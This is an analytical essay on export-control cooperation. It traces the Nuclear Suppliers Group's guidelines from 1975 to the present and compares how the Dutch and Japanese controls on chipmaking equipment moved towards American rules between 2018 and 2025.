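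Later that month his advisers offered him a choice between a low-profile meeting of the most advanced nuclear states and a large, publicised conference. He chose the small meeting, probably because it would be easier to manage. Publicity had also been a problem before, when word of the Western Suppliers Group got out in the 1960s and caused some consternation in countries such as South Africa.

The American proposal had five points. Suppliers would sell only for peaceful uses, which ruled out nuclear explosions of any kind, and only under IAEA safeguards. They would show "special restraint" over reprocessing and enrichment, which in the fuller version meant inspection of the buyer's whole nuclear programme and a preference for multinational plants. They would require physical protection against theft and might set strict conditions for sales to unstable regions.

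The United States took this paper to Moscow in October 1974. The Soviet Union was not yet a major exporter, but it could become one, and it had followed the treaty's rules in its nuclear dealings. Kissinger's advisers assumed it would take part. Their only doubt was whether it would mind being the one Communist state among American allies, so they suggested describing the seven countries as a nucleus that Soviet allies could join later. The Cold War turned out to matter little in these talks, since the Soviet Union favoured stricter safeguards than France did.

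### The assurances that brought France in

By 21 December 1974 Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union had agreed to attend the suppliers' meeting, but Japan had not replied. West Germany would attend if all the key suppliers did, including France, so one government's absence could make the whole project fail.

The French worried that if they joined the meeting, countries without a nuclear industry might accuse them of belonging to a cartel of the nuclear "haves". They might also find themselves isolated and under pressure to accept policies they disliked. But if they stayed away, they would look like renegades. American advisers thought France had its own reasons to cooperate, because more nuclear-armed states would dilute its status and new enrichment plants abroad would compete with the ones it was paying for. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing was more worried about proliferation than Washington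 knew. President Ford asked him to approve French participation when they met in Martinique in December.

French officials predicted that the talks would produce only the least common denominator. George Vest, the State Department official in charge, conceded that this was in the nature of such activities. On 7 April 1975 the French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, sent Kissinger a list of conditions, and Kissinger handed his reply to the French ambassador on 18 April. The State Department (1975) cabled the text to its Paris embassy. Kissinger gave these assurances:

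- the suppliers would decide by common agreement, without pressure on individual members;
- the meetings would be confidential and informal;
- no formal institution would enforce the decisions;
- there could be exceptions to commitments, or release from them;
- as a general rule, decisions would not be retroactive, which for France meant that they would not touch contracts it had already signed.

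Kissinger qualified only the last point, adding that "specific situations" might warrant special consideration. He also promised that nobody would discriminate against France for staying outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and he agreed to discuss French complaints about American licensing separately. He had given the least willing supplier a veto, which made the group's procedure follow Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule.

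The seven delegations met in London on 23 April 1975. (Burr's commentary gives 25 April, but Kissinger's letter and an American memorandum written after the meeting both give the 23rd.) In that memorandum, *145. Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal*, the two National Security Council staff members described general agreement on four conditions of sale: no nuclear explosives, safeguards on the exported item, physical security, and the same terms for any re-export. But they wrote that France would not make reprocessing and enrichment sales depend on inspection of the buyer's entire fuel cycle, and that West Germany generally supported France. The other governments, whatever they wanted themselves, would not accept stricter conditions than France did.

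### The quarrel over full-scope safeguards

A reactor supplied by Canada had produced the plutonium for the Indian test. At the third London meeting, in September 1975, the Canadians argued that suppliers should sell only to countries that put all their nuclear facilities under inspection. They called this condition full-scope safeguards, a term still in use. The alternative was to keep the Zangger Committee's approach, which did not require inspection of plants that a buyer had built itself.

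France considered the demand "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations". It had refused to join the treaty and would not impose the treaty's terms on its customers. French diplomats instead offered a "contamination principle", under which safeguards follow the material, and claimed that it would have practically the same effect as the Canadian plan. In August, Britain had explored a strong version of this principle, under which any facility that safeguarded material passed through would also come under inspection.

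Even the strong version was not equivalent. Inspectors could enter a buyer's own reprocessing plant if the buyer sent it used fuel from an imported reactor. But a buyer that mined its own uranium, irradiated it in its own reactor and reprocessed it in its own plant could keep inspectors out of the mine, the reactor and the plant.

France had little support in opposing full-scope safeguards. Stewart found in the British files that, before the September meeting, officials in London counted four of the seven suppliers in favour and expected two more to agree if France did. Washington had included the substance of the idea in its own five points, but the American delegation stayed out of the dispute. Elliott and Lodal explained to Kissinger why it should in *160. Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal*. They wrote that the United States could probably isolate France and West Germany but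 had too little leverage to change their positions. It had also promised the French not to isolate them, and a tough approach could cause the talks to collapse. Kissinger initialled his approval.

In October the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, complained to Kissinger over lunch about the "crass business interests" that treated proliferation as insoluble and wanted to keep selling. Kissinger answered that "an effort must be made", but American policy did not change.

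Elliott and Lodal's warning was plausible, and later events support it. The Carter administration, which took office in January 1977, reversed Kissinger's approach and lobbied for full-scope safeguards. Most members agreed, but France and West Germany still refused, and France talked of leaving the group. American diplomats dropped the pressure and persuaded France to stay.

The suppliers settled their text in early November 1975. A British compromise on full-scope safeguards satisfied nobody, and France agreed only to reconsider the question later. The United States had also wanted suppliers to be required to help run any reprocessing or enrichment plant they sold. Other delegations objected strongly, so the requirement became a recommendation. France gave its final approval around 28 November.

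### The guidelines, clause by clause

The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1978) contains the full text, which has 16 clauses. The first clause only sets the scope, which covers exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state, whether or not it belongs to the treaty.

| Clause | What suppliers agreed to do | Freedom that remained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2. Explosives | Sell Trigger List items only after the buyer's government formally rules out any nuclear explosive | Almost none: "peaceful" explosions count too |
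| 3. Physical protection | Agree with the buyer on protection against theft, at common minimum levels | The buyer's government does the guarding |
| 4–5. Safeguards | Sell listed items only under IAEA safeguards; reconsider the common requirements later | A supplier may make exceptions after consulting the others |
| 6. Copied plants | Require safeguards on reprocessing, enrichment and heavy-water plants that use the supplied technology | Plants that use a different process fall outside |
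| 7. Sensitive plants | "Exercise restraint", and encourage multinational plants | Each supplier decides what restraint means |
| 8. Enrichment level | Require the buyer not to enrich above 20 percent without consent | The supplier may consent |
| 9. Weapons-usable material | Seek a say over its reprocessing, storage and use | Only "whenever appropriate and practicable" |
| 10. Retransfer | Require the same assurances from the next buyer, and a right of consent for the most sensitive items | The supplier may consent |
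| 11–13. Supporting work | Help with physical security and IAEA inspections; encourage plant designs that are easy to inspect | Entirely a matter of effort |
| 14. Consultation | Consult on sensitive sales and after a suspected violation | On sales, only "as each deems appropriate"; no fixed penalty for a violation |
| 15. Prudence | Consider the risk that other technology transfers lead to uninspected material | Each supplier judges the risk |
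| 16. Amendment | Change the guidelines only by unanimous consent | Any member can block a change |

These rules were not a treaty, and nearly all of them were worded with "should". The suppliers used "will" about their own conduct only twice. They promised to reconsider their safeguards requirements whenever appropriate, and they promised that while they consulted about a violation, none of them would undercut measures the others might take against the buyer. The second promise covered backfilling, but only during the consultations.

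The strength of a clause depended more on whether anyone could tell when a supplier had ignored it than on how firmly it was worded. Selling a reactor without IAEA safeguards was a visible breach, but nobody could prove that a supplier had failed to exercise restraint, because a government that sold one reprocessing plant could point to another it had not sold.

Clause 6 was the most inventive. Suppose a supplier sold a reprocessing plant that used solvent extraction, the usual chemical method, and the plant started up in 1980. If the buyer opened another solvent-extraction plant before 2000, both sides would have to treat it as a copy and put it under inspection. The buyer could not avoid this by arguing that its own engineers had designed the second plant. The clause closed much of the loophole that selling know-how would otherwise create, but it did not cover a buyer who got the designs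 without a sale. It also covered only technical data "in physical form", and the supplying country decided which data counted as important.

The Trigger List built on the Zangger Committee's list and added technology, but its thresholds let small transactions through. A reactor was exempt if it was designed to produce no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year. At that rate, producing the roughly 6 kilograms used in the Nagasaki bomb would take 60 years. A country could also import up to 200 kilograms of deuterium a year, equivalent to about a tonne of heavy water, without triggering the controls. The list left out goods with both nuclear and other uses, although the suppliers knew this was a problem.

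### How deep the first agreement was

Before the suppliers had finished the text, American officials judged how far the agreement would change the suppliers' behaviour, which Downs and colleagues call its depth. Elliott and Lodal told Kissinger in September 1975 that the expected agreement would permit West Germany's sale to Brazil and French sales of reprocessing technology to South Korea and Pakistan. These were the sensitive deals that worried Washington most, and all three could go ahead with the right paperwork. In March 1976 Sauvagnargues told Kissinger that the sale to Pakistan was in keeping with the London principles, according to a letter summarised in the State Department's *France, 1973–1976*.

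In its paper for the June 1975 meeting, the United States proposed multinational ownership of every exported reprocessing or enrichment plant, with the supplier taking part in management. The final text reduced this to something suppliers "should encourage." The United States also wanted supplier and buyer to agree on where the buyer could reprocess and store nuclear material, but the final text made such agreement something to seek where practicable. It kept more of the proposed limits on enrichment and on copied plants, which burdened the buyer after the sale without requiring a supplier to give up an order.

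The guidelines did forbid sales without safeguards, and in the autumn of 1974 Washington had not known whether France would apply any. Elliott and Lodal considered even this a significant accomplishment. But French policy was already changing. In July 1975 French officials pointed out that they had considerably tightened the safeguards on the plant for Pakistan, and said they wanted to harmonise the rules so that no supplier could win business by asking for weaker safeguards. The agreement probably sped up this change and made it harder to reverse. That had some value, because buyers could turn from one supplier to another and each supplier had feared that a rival would offer laxer terms.

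The first agreement constrained the terms of a sale fairly heavily but did very little to limit whether members could sell. Members gave up the option of competing for sales by offering weaker safeguards, but they did not forgo selling any reprocessing or enrichment plant that they are known to have wanted to sell at the time. The later cancellations came from pressure outside the group. Vest judged that the guidelines closed many loopholes in earlier agreements but could not stop a country from developing a bomb with its own technology.

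### Publication, and fourteen years without a meeting

In 1976 the group added Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden, East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia. The United States then lobbied for a long-term regime to restrain reprocessing and enrichment exports. The least willing supplier varied. This time France was supportive, while West Germany was uncomfortable because of its deal with Brazil.

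Secrecy was becoming a problem for the suppliers. The *Financial Times* had described the state of the talks in October 1975, which dismayed British officials, who feared losing French cooperation. Developing countries suspected a secret cartel, and exporting companies needed to know the rules. The State Department disliked publishing guidelines that did not require full-scope safeguards, but in September 1977 the members agreed to send them to the IAEA. Fifteen governments, now including Switzerland, sent them in separate letters on 11 January 1978. The agency published the guidelines in February as Information Circular 254, or INFCIRC/254.

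The letters show that the members were only loosely bound to one another. Each government declared its own decision to follow the guidelines. Belgium, Japan and Switzerland added that they could not yet fully apply the rules on technology because they lacked the necessary laws. Canada reserved the right to apply further principles. Poland and Czechoslovakia announced that they would sell only under full-scope safeguards, while the Soviet Union promised to keep working for an agreement on such safeguards. These stricter conditions had little effect on buyers who could go to France or West Germany.

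The full group did not meet again until March 1991. Burr attributes the break to disagreement over the next steps, above all full-scope safeguards. Stewart puts more of the responsibility on the United States. The Carter administration cared most about reprocessing and moved that question into an international study of nuclear fuel cycles. Joseph Nye, its senior official for nonproliferation, told Stewart decades later that this had shelved full-scope safeguards. France argued that a new meeting would revive suspicion among developing countries, and at one point said it would oppose one. But a British note of May 1978 records French officials saying they would not stand in the way if there was a general wish to meet. West Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union all wanted to continue. The United States could probably have secured a meeting if it had pushed for one, but not the agreement it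 wanted.

Pakistan exposed a gap in the Trigger List when it began buying parts for enrichment centrifuges. As early as 1976 Britain had information that Pakistan might be seeking inverters, which supply electricity at a chosen frequency. Most inverters have ordinary industrial uses, but some run at the high frequencies that centrifuges need. The Trigger List did not cover them. In 1978 Britain decided to control its own exports and then approached other manufacturing countries one by one, starting with the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland. Britain's trade department accepted the controls reluctantly because it feared harming ordinary trade. In 1981 Britain proposed controls on centrifuge components in the Zangger Committee, but the results were limited because the committee's mandate covered only goods specially designed for nuclear use.

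Stewart thinks a functioning Suppliers Group would probably have coordinated such controls, but this seems too confident. British officials also avoided the group because they did not want to give Moscow an opening in Pakistan, and because France preferred informal approaches. Regular meetings would not have removed either obstacle, but they would have made it easier to compare lists and notice what was missing.

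### Iraq and the reforms of 1992

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a large secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The programme had relied heavily on imported dual-use goods, such as machine tools, which have both civilian and nuclear uses. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had accepted full-scope safeguards, so the Canadian proposal of 1975 would not have stopped it. Inspectors at the time mainly checked what a country declared, and Iraq had not declared the programme. To stop such a buyer, suppliers had to control the ordinary-looking equipment it used to build its own plants.

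At a meeting already planned for March 1991 in The Hague, members set up a working group on dual-use exports, which met four times in nine months. The resulting list had some 65 items, by the count in VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*, and became Part 2 of the guidelines, alongside the original Part 1. Buyers of these goods do not need full-scope safeguards, a condition that would be ill-suited to selling a lathe to a car factory. Suppliers instead consider the end use and the risk of diversion.

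Under the new rules, members also agreed to meet at least once a year, exchange information and report the licences they refused. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*, other members are then expected not to make an identical or similar sale. This was the group's first standing arrangement against backfilling. It also addressed Stigler's problem of detection, because a buyer could no longer try one licensing office after another without leaving a record. The early notices circulated slowly, so members began using a computerised system to speed them up.

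The dispute of 1975 ended because France changed its position. By March 1991 it was telling others it could accept full-scope safeguards, and it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1992. The end of the Cold War had weakened the old Gaullist case for standing apart, and Iraq had given suppliers more reason to tighten controls. At a Warsaw meeting that ended on 3 April 1992, the members made full-scope safeguards a condition of all significant new nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. They allowed exceptions on safety grounds and let existing contracts run.

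The commitment to require full-scope safeguards went further than that of 1975 because it excluded some countries as customers altogether, including India, Pakistan and Israel. But the United States had required such safeguards by law since 1978, Germany had also adopted the policy, and British officials noted that most members had already announced some form of it. Those earlier policies varied, and members had applied them inconsistently. Most governments benefited because their competitors now had the same rule.

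Even in 1992 the members could agree only to exercise restraint over reprocessing and enrichment plants. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1992), published that July, has a more detailed Trigger List but keeps the 1978 wording on restraint. It also keeps the old safeguards clause; the Warsaw decision entered the text in a later revision. The members rewrote the clauses on sensitive plants after nearly two decades of argument. In the version reprinted by EDAM (2012), a Turkish research centre, suppliers should still exercise "a policy of restraint".

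### Consensus among 48 governments

The group still decides everything by consensus, though it has grown from seven members to 48. If each member independently approved a proposal with probability 0.98, an invented figure, all seven would approve it with probability 0.87 and all 48 with probability 0.38. Members influence one another, so the real odds differ, but a larger group gives more governments a chance to object. The veto also protects existing rules, because loosening the guidelines requires everyone's consent, just as tightening them does.

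Members do approve technical changes to the lists, which experts review and propose to the annual plenary meeting. In 2025 they adjusted the entry for turboexpanders, machines that cool a gas by letting it expand, to match the machines' actual operating temperatures. According to slides that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) presented at that year's treaty review conference, the group posts agreed changes on its website every year and sends them to the IAEA every three years, and each government chooses which of the two dates to act on. The IAEA published the decisions of 2023, 2024 and 2025 on 21 April 2026. Two members can therefore apply different lists for nearly three years without either breaking a commitment.

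The text changes slowly on the more sensitive subjects. A five-year review of enrichment technology concluded in 2024 that the relevant clause needed no change, as Tropepi (2026) reported for the Argentine chair in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*. That conclusion may be technically right, and it is also the easiest one for 48 governments to accept.

New members need unanimous approval too. The United States pushed for India's admission in June 2016, but China objected that India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that other countries outside the treaty also wanted to join. India has been able to buy from members since a waiver in 2008, but it has no vote on the rules. It was still seeking admission in 2026, when Slovakia reiterated its support during a visit by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, according to the India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach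 for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

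## How Dutch and Japanese controls moved towards American rules, 2018 to 2025

The nuclear suppliers negotiated one text, which each government then declared it would follow. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan instead reached a private understanding and published no common text. The Dutch and Japanese governments then each wrote their own regulation. Those regulations are the best public evidence of what the three governments agreed, and they differ from the American rules in ways that matter to a Chinese buyer.

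### The withheld licence for EUV machines

The Dutch government needed no new rule for its first restriction because EUV machines were already on the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list. The Arrangement is a group of states, formed after the Cold War, that agrees which weapons and dual-use goods its members should license for export. Its members include the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and Russia. Each member decides for itself whether to grant a licence, so the Dutch government could keep ASML from selling EUV machines to China by not granting the company a licence.

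Accounts differ on when the Dutch government stopped granting licences to export EUV machines to China. CSIS gives 2019, while the law firm Mayer Brown, in *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023), dates the block on ASML's advanced equipment to 2018. The difference may arise because a government that withholds a licence publishes no dated decision. ASML had no competitor in EUV, so the Dutch refusal alone left China without a supplier.

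The Netherlands and Japan still did not require export licences for immersion DUV machines. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American advisory body, proposed that all three countries adopt a presumption of denial for licences to export EUV and immersion machines. It expected this to slow Chinese production of 7- and 5-nanometre chips. It also expected Chinese companies to have trouble repairing or replacing the machines they already owned, which would limit their output of all chips at 16 nanometres and below.

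### Why Washington acted first

The United States had been pressing the Dutch and Japanese governments well before October 2022, as Swanson (2023) reported in *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology*. It consulted them about the rule of 7 October and then issued it alone. CSIS gives two reasons. Chinese companies were buying equipment as fast as they could in anticipation of controls, so each month of negotiation let them buy more. The administration also wanted to show that it would not ask allies to accept losses that it had spared American companies.

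This was a gamble, because the American rule let ASML and Nikon keep selling immersion scanners unless their own governments stopped them. Those governments worried that competitors would take over any business their companies gave up in China. In December 2022 the United States put Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's most advanced lithography company, on the Entity List. CSIS thinks this probably helped win the two governments over, because the listing made it harder for the Chinese company to buy the foreign parts it needed to catch up.

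The Dutch government was also preparing its own grounds for action. On 1 December 2022, eight weeks before the understanding, it sent parliament a framework for controlling exports of chip technology. Its three goals were to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, avoid unwanted long-term dependence on other countries, and preserve Dutch technological leadership. The third goal can justify either allowing or refusing a sale, because a refusal may slow a Chinese rival but also deprives ASML of money for research.

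### An understanding without a text

On 27 January 2023, after meetings with American national security officials in Washington, the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to restrict some shipments to China. None of the three governments announced the agreement. People with knowledge of the talks told CSIS that it included a restriction on advanced lithography and a commitment not to supply substitutes for the American equipment that China could no longer buy. The nuclear suppliers' guidelines of 1978 also contained a promise against undercutting, but it applied only while suppliers consulted about a violation. The 2023 promise sounds broader, although its wording is secret.

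Fear of Chinese retaliation was the main reason for secrecy, according to CSIS and Mayer Brown. Dutch and Japanese companies did business in China, and the Chinese government had used trade restrictions as punishment before. For similar reasons, the Dutch and Japanese governments drafted their own measures instead of copying the American ones. Secrecy gave them limited protection. Soon after the Dutch government explained its plans in March, the law firm A&O Shearman noted in *The Netherlands joins the U.S. in restricting semiconductor exports to China* that China had lodged a diplomatic protest against the Netherlands.

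Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal" because they had not yet worked out all the details. The governments still had to decide which machines to cover and confirm that they had the legal power to cover them. The vaguer word was probably also politically useful, because it let each government present its regulation as its own decision. The Dutch trade minister did this in February 2024, telling parliament in written answers that the Netherlands had introduced its licence requirement independently and that the measure was neutral between countries (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Zeedijk*, 2024). Asked whether Washington had requested the withdrawal of particular licences, the minister declined to discuss talks with allies.

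### The formula that brought in immersion machines

The Wassenaar list did not cover immersion machines. It covers a lithography machine if the wavelength of its light is shorter than 193 nanometres, or if its "minimum resolvable feature size" (MRF) is 45 nanometres or less. Immersion machines use light of exactly 193 nanometres, so they pass the first test. The second test is the Rayleigh formula with a fixed number, K, in place of the factor that engineers can adjust:

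MRF = K × λ / NA

Everything depends on K. Japan's older lithography entry, reproduced by CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre that advises exporters on security controls, has the same two tests as the Wassenaar list and sets K at 0.35. The Dutch regulation of 2023 sets it at 0.25, the physical minimum for a single exposure. With the wavelengths and apertures given earlier for typical machines, the results in nanometres are:

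| Machine | MRF with K = 0.35 | MRF with K = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dry DUV (NA 0.93) | 72.6 | 51.9 |
| Immersion DUV (NA 1.35) | 50.0 | 35.7 |
| EUV (NA 0.33) | 14.3 | 10.2 |

With the constant at 0.35, a machine using 193-nanometre light would need an aperture of 1.50 to come under control, and immersion machines reach only 1.35. At 0.25, an aperture of 1.08 is enough. Changing the constant therefore brought immersion machines under the 45-nanometre control, while dry machines remained uncontrolled.

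The formula does not account for multiple patterning, which depends as much on accurate alignment as on resolution because a misplaced line can ruin the chip. The Dutch government added a limit on "dedicated chuck overlay", which measures how accurately a machine places a new pattern on one it has already printed. Its 2023 regulation covered immersion machines only if their overlay was 1.50 nanometres or less. This included ASML's NXT:2000i and later models, according to a company statement reported by Silicon Semiconductor.

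### The Japanese and Dutch regulations of 2023

The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced the plan in a letter of 8 March 2023, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023). She described the choice of items as surgical and mentioned talks with "international partners", but named neither China nor the United States. She preferred to add the machines to the Wassenaar list and promised to propose it. But Wassenaar decides by consensus and Russia could block the addition, so the Netherlands would make a national list in the meantime.

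Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published a draft ordinance on 31 March, issued the final version on 23 May and put it into force on 23 July. METI's outline of the changes (2023) says the ministry added the 23 new items to complement the Wassenaar Arrangement, taking account of the latest controls in other countries concerned. The outline does not mention China. "China is not the only risk out there," a Japanese official said, according to TechHQ's *Japan announces restrictions on chip gear exports*.

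Japanese exporters found this reticence confusing. In comments on the draft (2023), CISTEC welcomed the measure as a first step in cooperation among a few like-minded countries that have the technology. A government advisory panel had recommended such cooperation in June 2021. CISTEC said the ministry's explanation to the press did not match that recommendation, and asked the ministry to make the connection clear.

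The Dutch regulation appeared on 30 June and took effect on 1 September. Its text in the government gazette, Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), lists advanced lithography machines, three kinds of deposition tool, EUV pellicles (thin membranes that protect the mask carrying the circuit pattern) and equipment for making the pellicles. The ministry expected 24 licence applications at the start and 20 a year after that. One licence can cover several shipments, so these figures do not show how many machines the rule affected.

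On the day of Schreinemacher's letter, ASML said in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) that it did not expect the Dutch plan to have a material effect on its business. Companies have good reason to reassure their investors, but the statement still suggests that the first Dutch step was fairly shallow, in Downs and colleagues' sense of the word.

### The three rule books compared

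On 1 October 2023, with both regulations in force and before the next American revision, the rules compared as follows.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listed tools | 11 types that, by CSIS's account, only American companies could supply | Lithography, three kinds of deposition, EUV pellicles and equipment for making them | 23 items: 11 for deposition, 4 for lithography, 3 for etching, 3 for cleaning, 1 for annealing, 1 for inspection |
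| Immersion machines | Not among the 11 | Overlay of 1.50 nm or less | All |
| China named | Yes | No | No |
| Companies named | Yes, on the Entity List | None in the regulation | None in the ordinance |
| Control by type of factory | Logic at 16/14 nm or newer, DRAM at 18 nm or less, NAND with 128 layers or more | None | None |
| Components | Parts for listed tools, and all controlled goods bound for restricted factories | Specially designed parts and accessories | Parts and accessories |
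| Servicing | U.S. persons need a licence to help restricted factories | Software and technology for using the listed tools | Programs for using the listed tools, but technology only for designing or making them |
| Licensing policy | Presumption of denial for Chinese-owned plants, case by case for plants owned by companies from friendly countries | Case by case | Individual licence for China, simpler procedure for 42 countries and regions |

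The entry on Japanese immersion machines is based on indirect evidence. Tom's Hardware reported in *Japan Officially Restricts Sales of Chipmaking Equipment to China* that the list covered all such machines. CISTEC had asked the ministry to add an overlay limit in its detailed comments on the draft (2023), which implies that the draft had none.

The main difference is that a Dutch or Japanese exporter can usually tell from a machine's specifications whether it needs a licence, while an American exporter also has to find out what the buyer's factory makes. CISTEC preferred the Japanese method of controlling machines by their specifications because it was clearer and less work for companies. Its drawback is that general-purpose equipment stays uncontrolled even when it goes to a factory that makes advanced chips.

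The Netherlands and Japan do not name China in their controls, so their licence requirements also apply to sales to friendly countries. Japan eased the requirement with bulk licences, which let an exporter make many shipments under one permit. Jiji Press (2023) reported that these are available for 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, while exports to China need individual permission.

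Licensing practice is much harder to compare than the lists. Dutch officials weigh the product, its possible uses, the end user and the destination against the three goals of the 2022 framework. The trade minister told parliament in February 2024 that the government had granted a few licences for China, although A&O Shearman had expected in March 2023 that it would grant none. The Dutch government does not comment on individual licences, and CSIS had pointed out that it could switch to a presumption of denial without publishing the change. Under the same regulation, officials could therefore refuse nearly all licences one year and grant them routinely the next, and outsiders would have to infer the change from shipments.

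### One factory and two machines

A hypothetical Chinese-owned factory makes 14-nanometre logic chips, as some SMIC plants did in 2022, and no government restricts it by name. On 1 October 2023 it wants to buy a deposition tool suitable for making both old and new chips. The tool falls below every threshold on the American, Dutch and Japanese control lists.

An American company needs a licence because of what the factory makes, and would almost certainly not get one. A Dutch or Japanese company needs no licence under its own country's list-based controls, because the tool is not listed. It must still check that controlled American parts make up no more than 25 percent of the tool's value and that no U.S. person helps with the sale or installation. The Dutch and Japanese governments also have general powers over unlisted goods. The European power mentioned by CSIS applies to goods that may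 be used for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles that carry them, a link that would be hard to prove for an ordinary tool in a commercial chip factory.

The Dutch and Japanese sales would break no law. They would break the January 2023 promise not to backfill if it covers every tool that American companies are barred from selling to this factory, but not if it covers only the 11 listed types. Outsiders cannot tell which, because they have not seen the terms. If the factory made 28-nanometre chips instead, all three companies could sell it the tool without a licence.

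Suppose the same factory wants an immersion scanner with an overlay of 2.0 nanometres. No American company makes one. Nikon would need an individual licence from the Japanese government, while ASML would need none from the Dutch government, whose rule covers only scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. Because the factory could buy from either company, the stricter Japanese rule would mainly move the order from Japan to the Netherlands rather than prevent the purchase, unless American rules on foreign-made goods blocked ASML's sale.

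### Later steps, 2023 to 2025

The governments closed the difference over older immersion machines a year later and then extended their lists to new kinds of tool.

| In force | Government | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 November 2023 | United States | Revised rule on chipmaking tools |
| 7 September 2024 | Netherlands | Immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm |
| 8 September 2024 | Japan | New thresholds in seven entries, including the one for immersion machines |
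| 1 April 2025 | Netherlands | Inspection and measuring tools, more deposition and cleaning tools, upgrades that speed up scanners, lithography software |
| 28 May 2025 | Japan | Inspection and measuring tools, more etching and deposition tools, scanner upgrades, design and lithography software |
| 15 November 2025 | European Union | Newest immersion machines and several other Dutch items added to the EU-wide list |

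The American revision was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). ASML would need a licence for the scanner in the example under the Dutch change of 2024, published in the Staatscourant as *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024). The Dutch government published the change on 6 September and put it into force the next day, giving short notice to spare the industry considerable harm. It expected only nine applications at first and five a year afterwards.

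Japan's revision took effect one day after the Dutch one. The timing was probably deliberate, since Japan had published its date in July and the Dutch minister signed the new regulation on 2 September. According to its slides on the revision (2024), METI wanted to secure a level playing field and had again considered other countries' controls. If Japan's earlier rule covered a wider range of immersion machines than the Dutch one, it put Nikon at a disadvantage to ASML. The governments could remove that disadvantage by tightening the Dutch rule or loosening the Japanese one, and the Dutch government tightened its rule.

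The additions of 2025 match almost number for number. The American entry for wafer inspection, quoted by CISTEC (2026) in its guide to the Japanese rules, covers tools that accept wafers of at least 300 millimetres and can detect defects of 21 nanometres or less. The tool must also have one of four features:

- a light source with a wavelength below 400 nanometres;
- an electron beam with a resolution of 1.65 nanometres or better;
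- a cold field emission source, which produces a very fine electron beam;
- two or more electron-beam sources.

All these figures also appear in the Dutch list, published in the Staatscourant as *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), and in the Japanese list, set out in METI's slides on the 2025 amendments. Officials in three countries would hardly have chosen 1.65 nanometres independently, so they almost certainly worked from shared drafts. For tools that measure overlay, the Dutch and Japanese lists both specify an accuracy of 0.5 nanometres and a limit of 25 milliseconds for fast switching between wavelengths.

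Small differences remain even between parallel Dutch and Japanese entries. For example, both cover a kind of deposition tool that injects liquid metal compounds into a chamber, but the Dutch entry applies to tools that inject more than two such compounds and the Japanese entry to tools that inject two or more. A tool that injects exactly two would therefore need a Japanese licence but not a Dutch one. The difference may be a drafting error, but customs officers have to apply the rules as written.

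### The legal limits and the Wassenaar claim

In 2023, the Dutch and Japanese governments both applied unilateral controls on items outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a CSIS paper from spring 2026, is therefore wrong as a statement about law when it says that they "cannot apply unilateral controls" on such items. The paper makes this claim as one of its arguments against the MATCH Act, the American bill that would cover ASML's sales to China.

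According to its full title, the Dutch regulation covers equipment not listed in Annex I, the EU's common control list. Schreinemacher relied on Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which lets a member state require licences for unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights. Dutch law already gave the minister the power to use that article. In Japan, the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires permission for exports that could hinder international peace and security, and METI names the goods by ordinance. METI added the 23 items by changing the ordinance, without a new act of parliament.

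The 2026 CSIS paper also argues that the two countries could join a small group controlling DUV equipment only after intensive work by their legislatures. This may be true of a binding treaty, but both countries introduced national controls much faster. The Dutch regulation appeared less than four months after Schreinemacher's letter, and Japan took about as long to go from draft to enforcement. In 2023, CSIS had expected that the Dutch cabinet could act without a vote in parliament. It was right about that, although it had guessed at a different legal route, through the EU's rule on goods for weapons of mass destruction. The 2026 claim makes more sense as a loose description of politics, since both governments prefer agreements that also bind their competitors.

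A Dutch control must also be justified on grounds of public security or human rights, and a wish to preserve technological leadership would not be enough alone. The Dutch regulation applies only to exports from the Netherlands to places outside the European Union. A shipment to Germany therefore needs no licence under it, and Germany would require one for the onward sale only if it had its own rule. Article 10 allows other member states to adopt a neighbour's list, but no state had used it before. Schreinemacher doubted that many would do so quickly, since few of them have such equipment.

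The European Commission closed part of this gap in 2025. On 8 September it added the newest class of immersion machines, several deposition tools and EUV pellicles to Annex I. The change applied from 15 November in all 27 member states. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025) explains that the Commission used its delegated power to amend the list, although CSIS had expected in 2023 that a European control would need the unanimous consent of the member governments. Older immersion machines and measuring tools stayed on the Dutch national list, so the Union still had no common rule for them.

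### How far the rules are aligned

The lists could fairly be called aligned at the end of 2025. The Netherlands and Japan now require licences for several types of tool at the same thresholds, and the American entry for wafer inspection tools matches theirs. This makes it harder for a buyer to exploit differences between the countries' rules by switching suppliers. It probably also helps explain why the United States exempted both countries from the foreign direct product rule for tools that it issued in December 2024.

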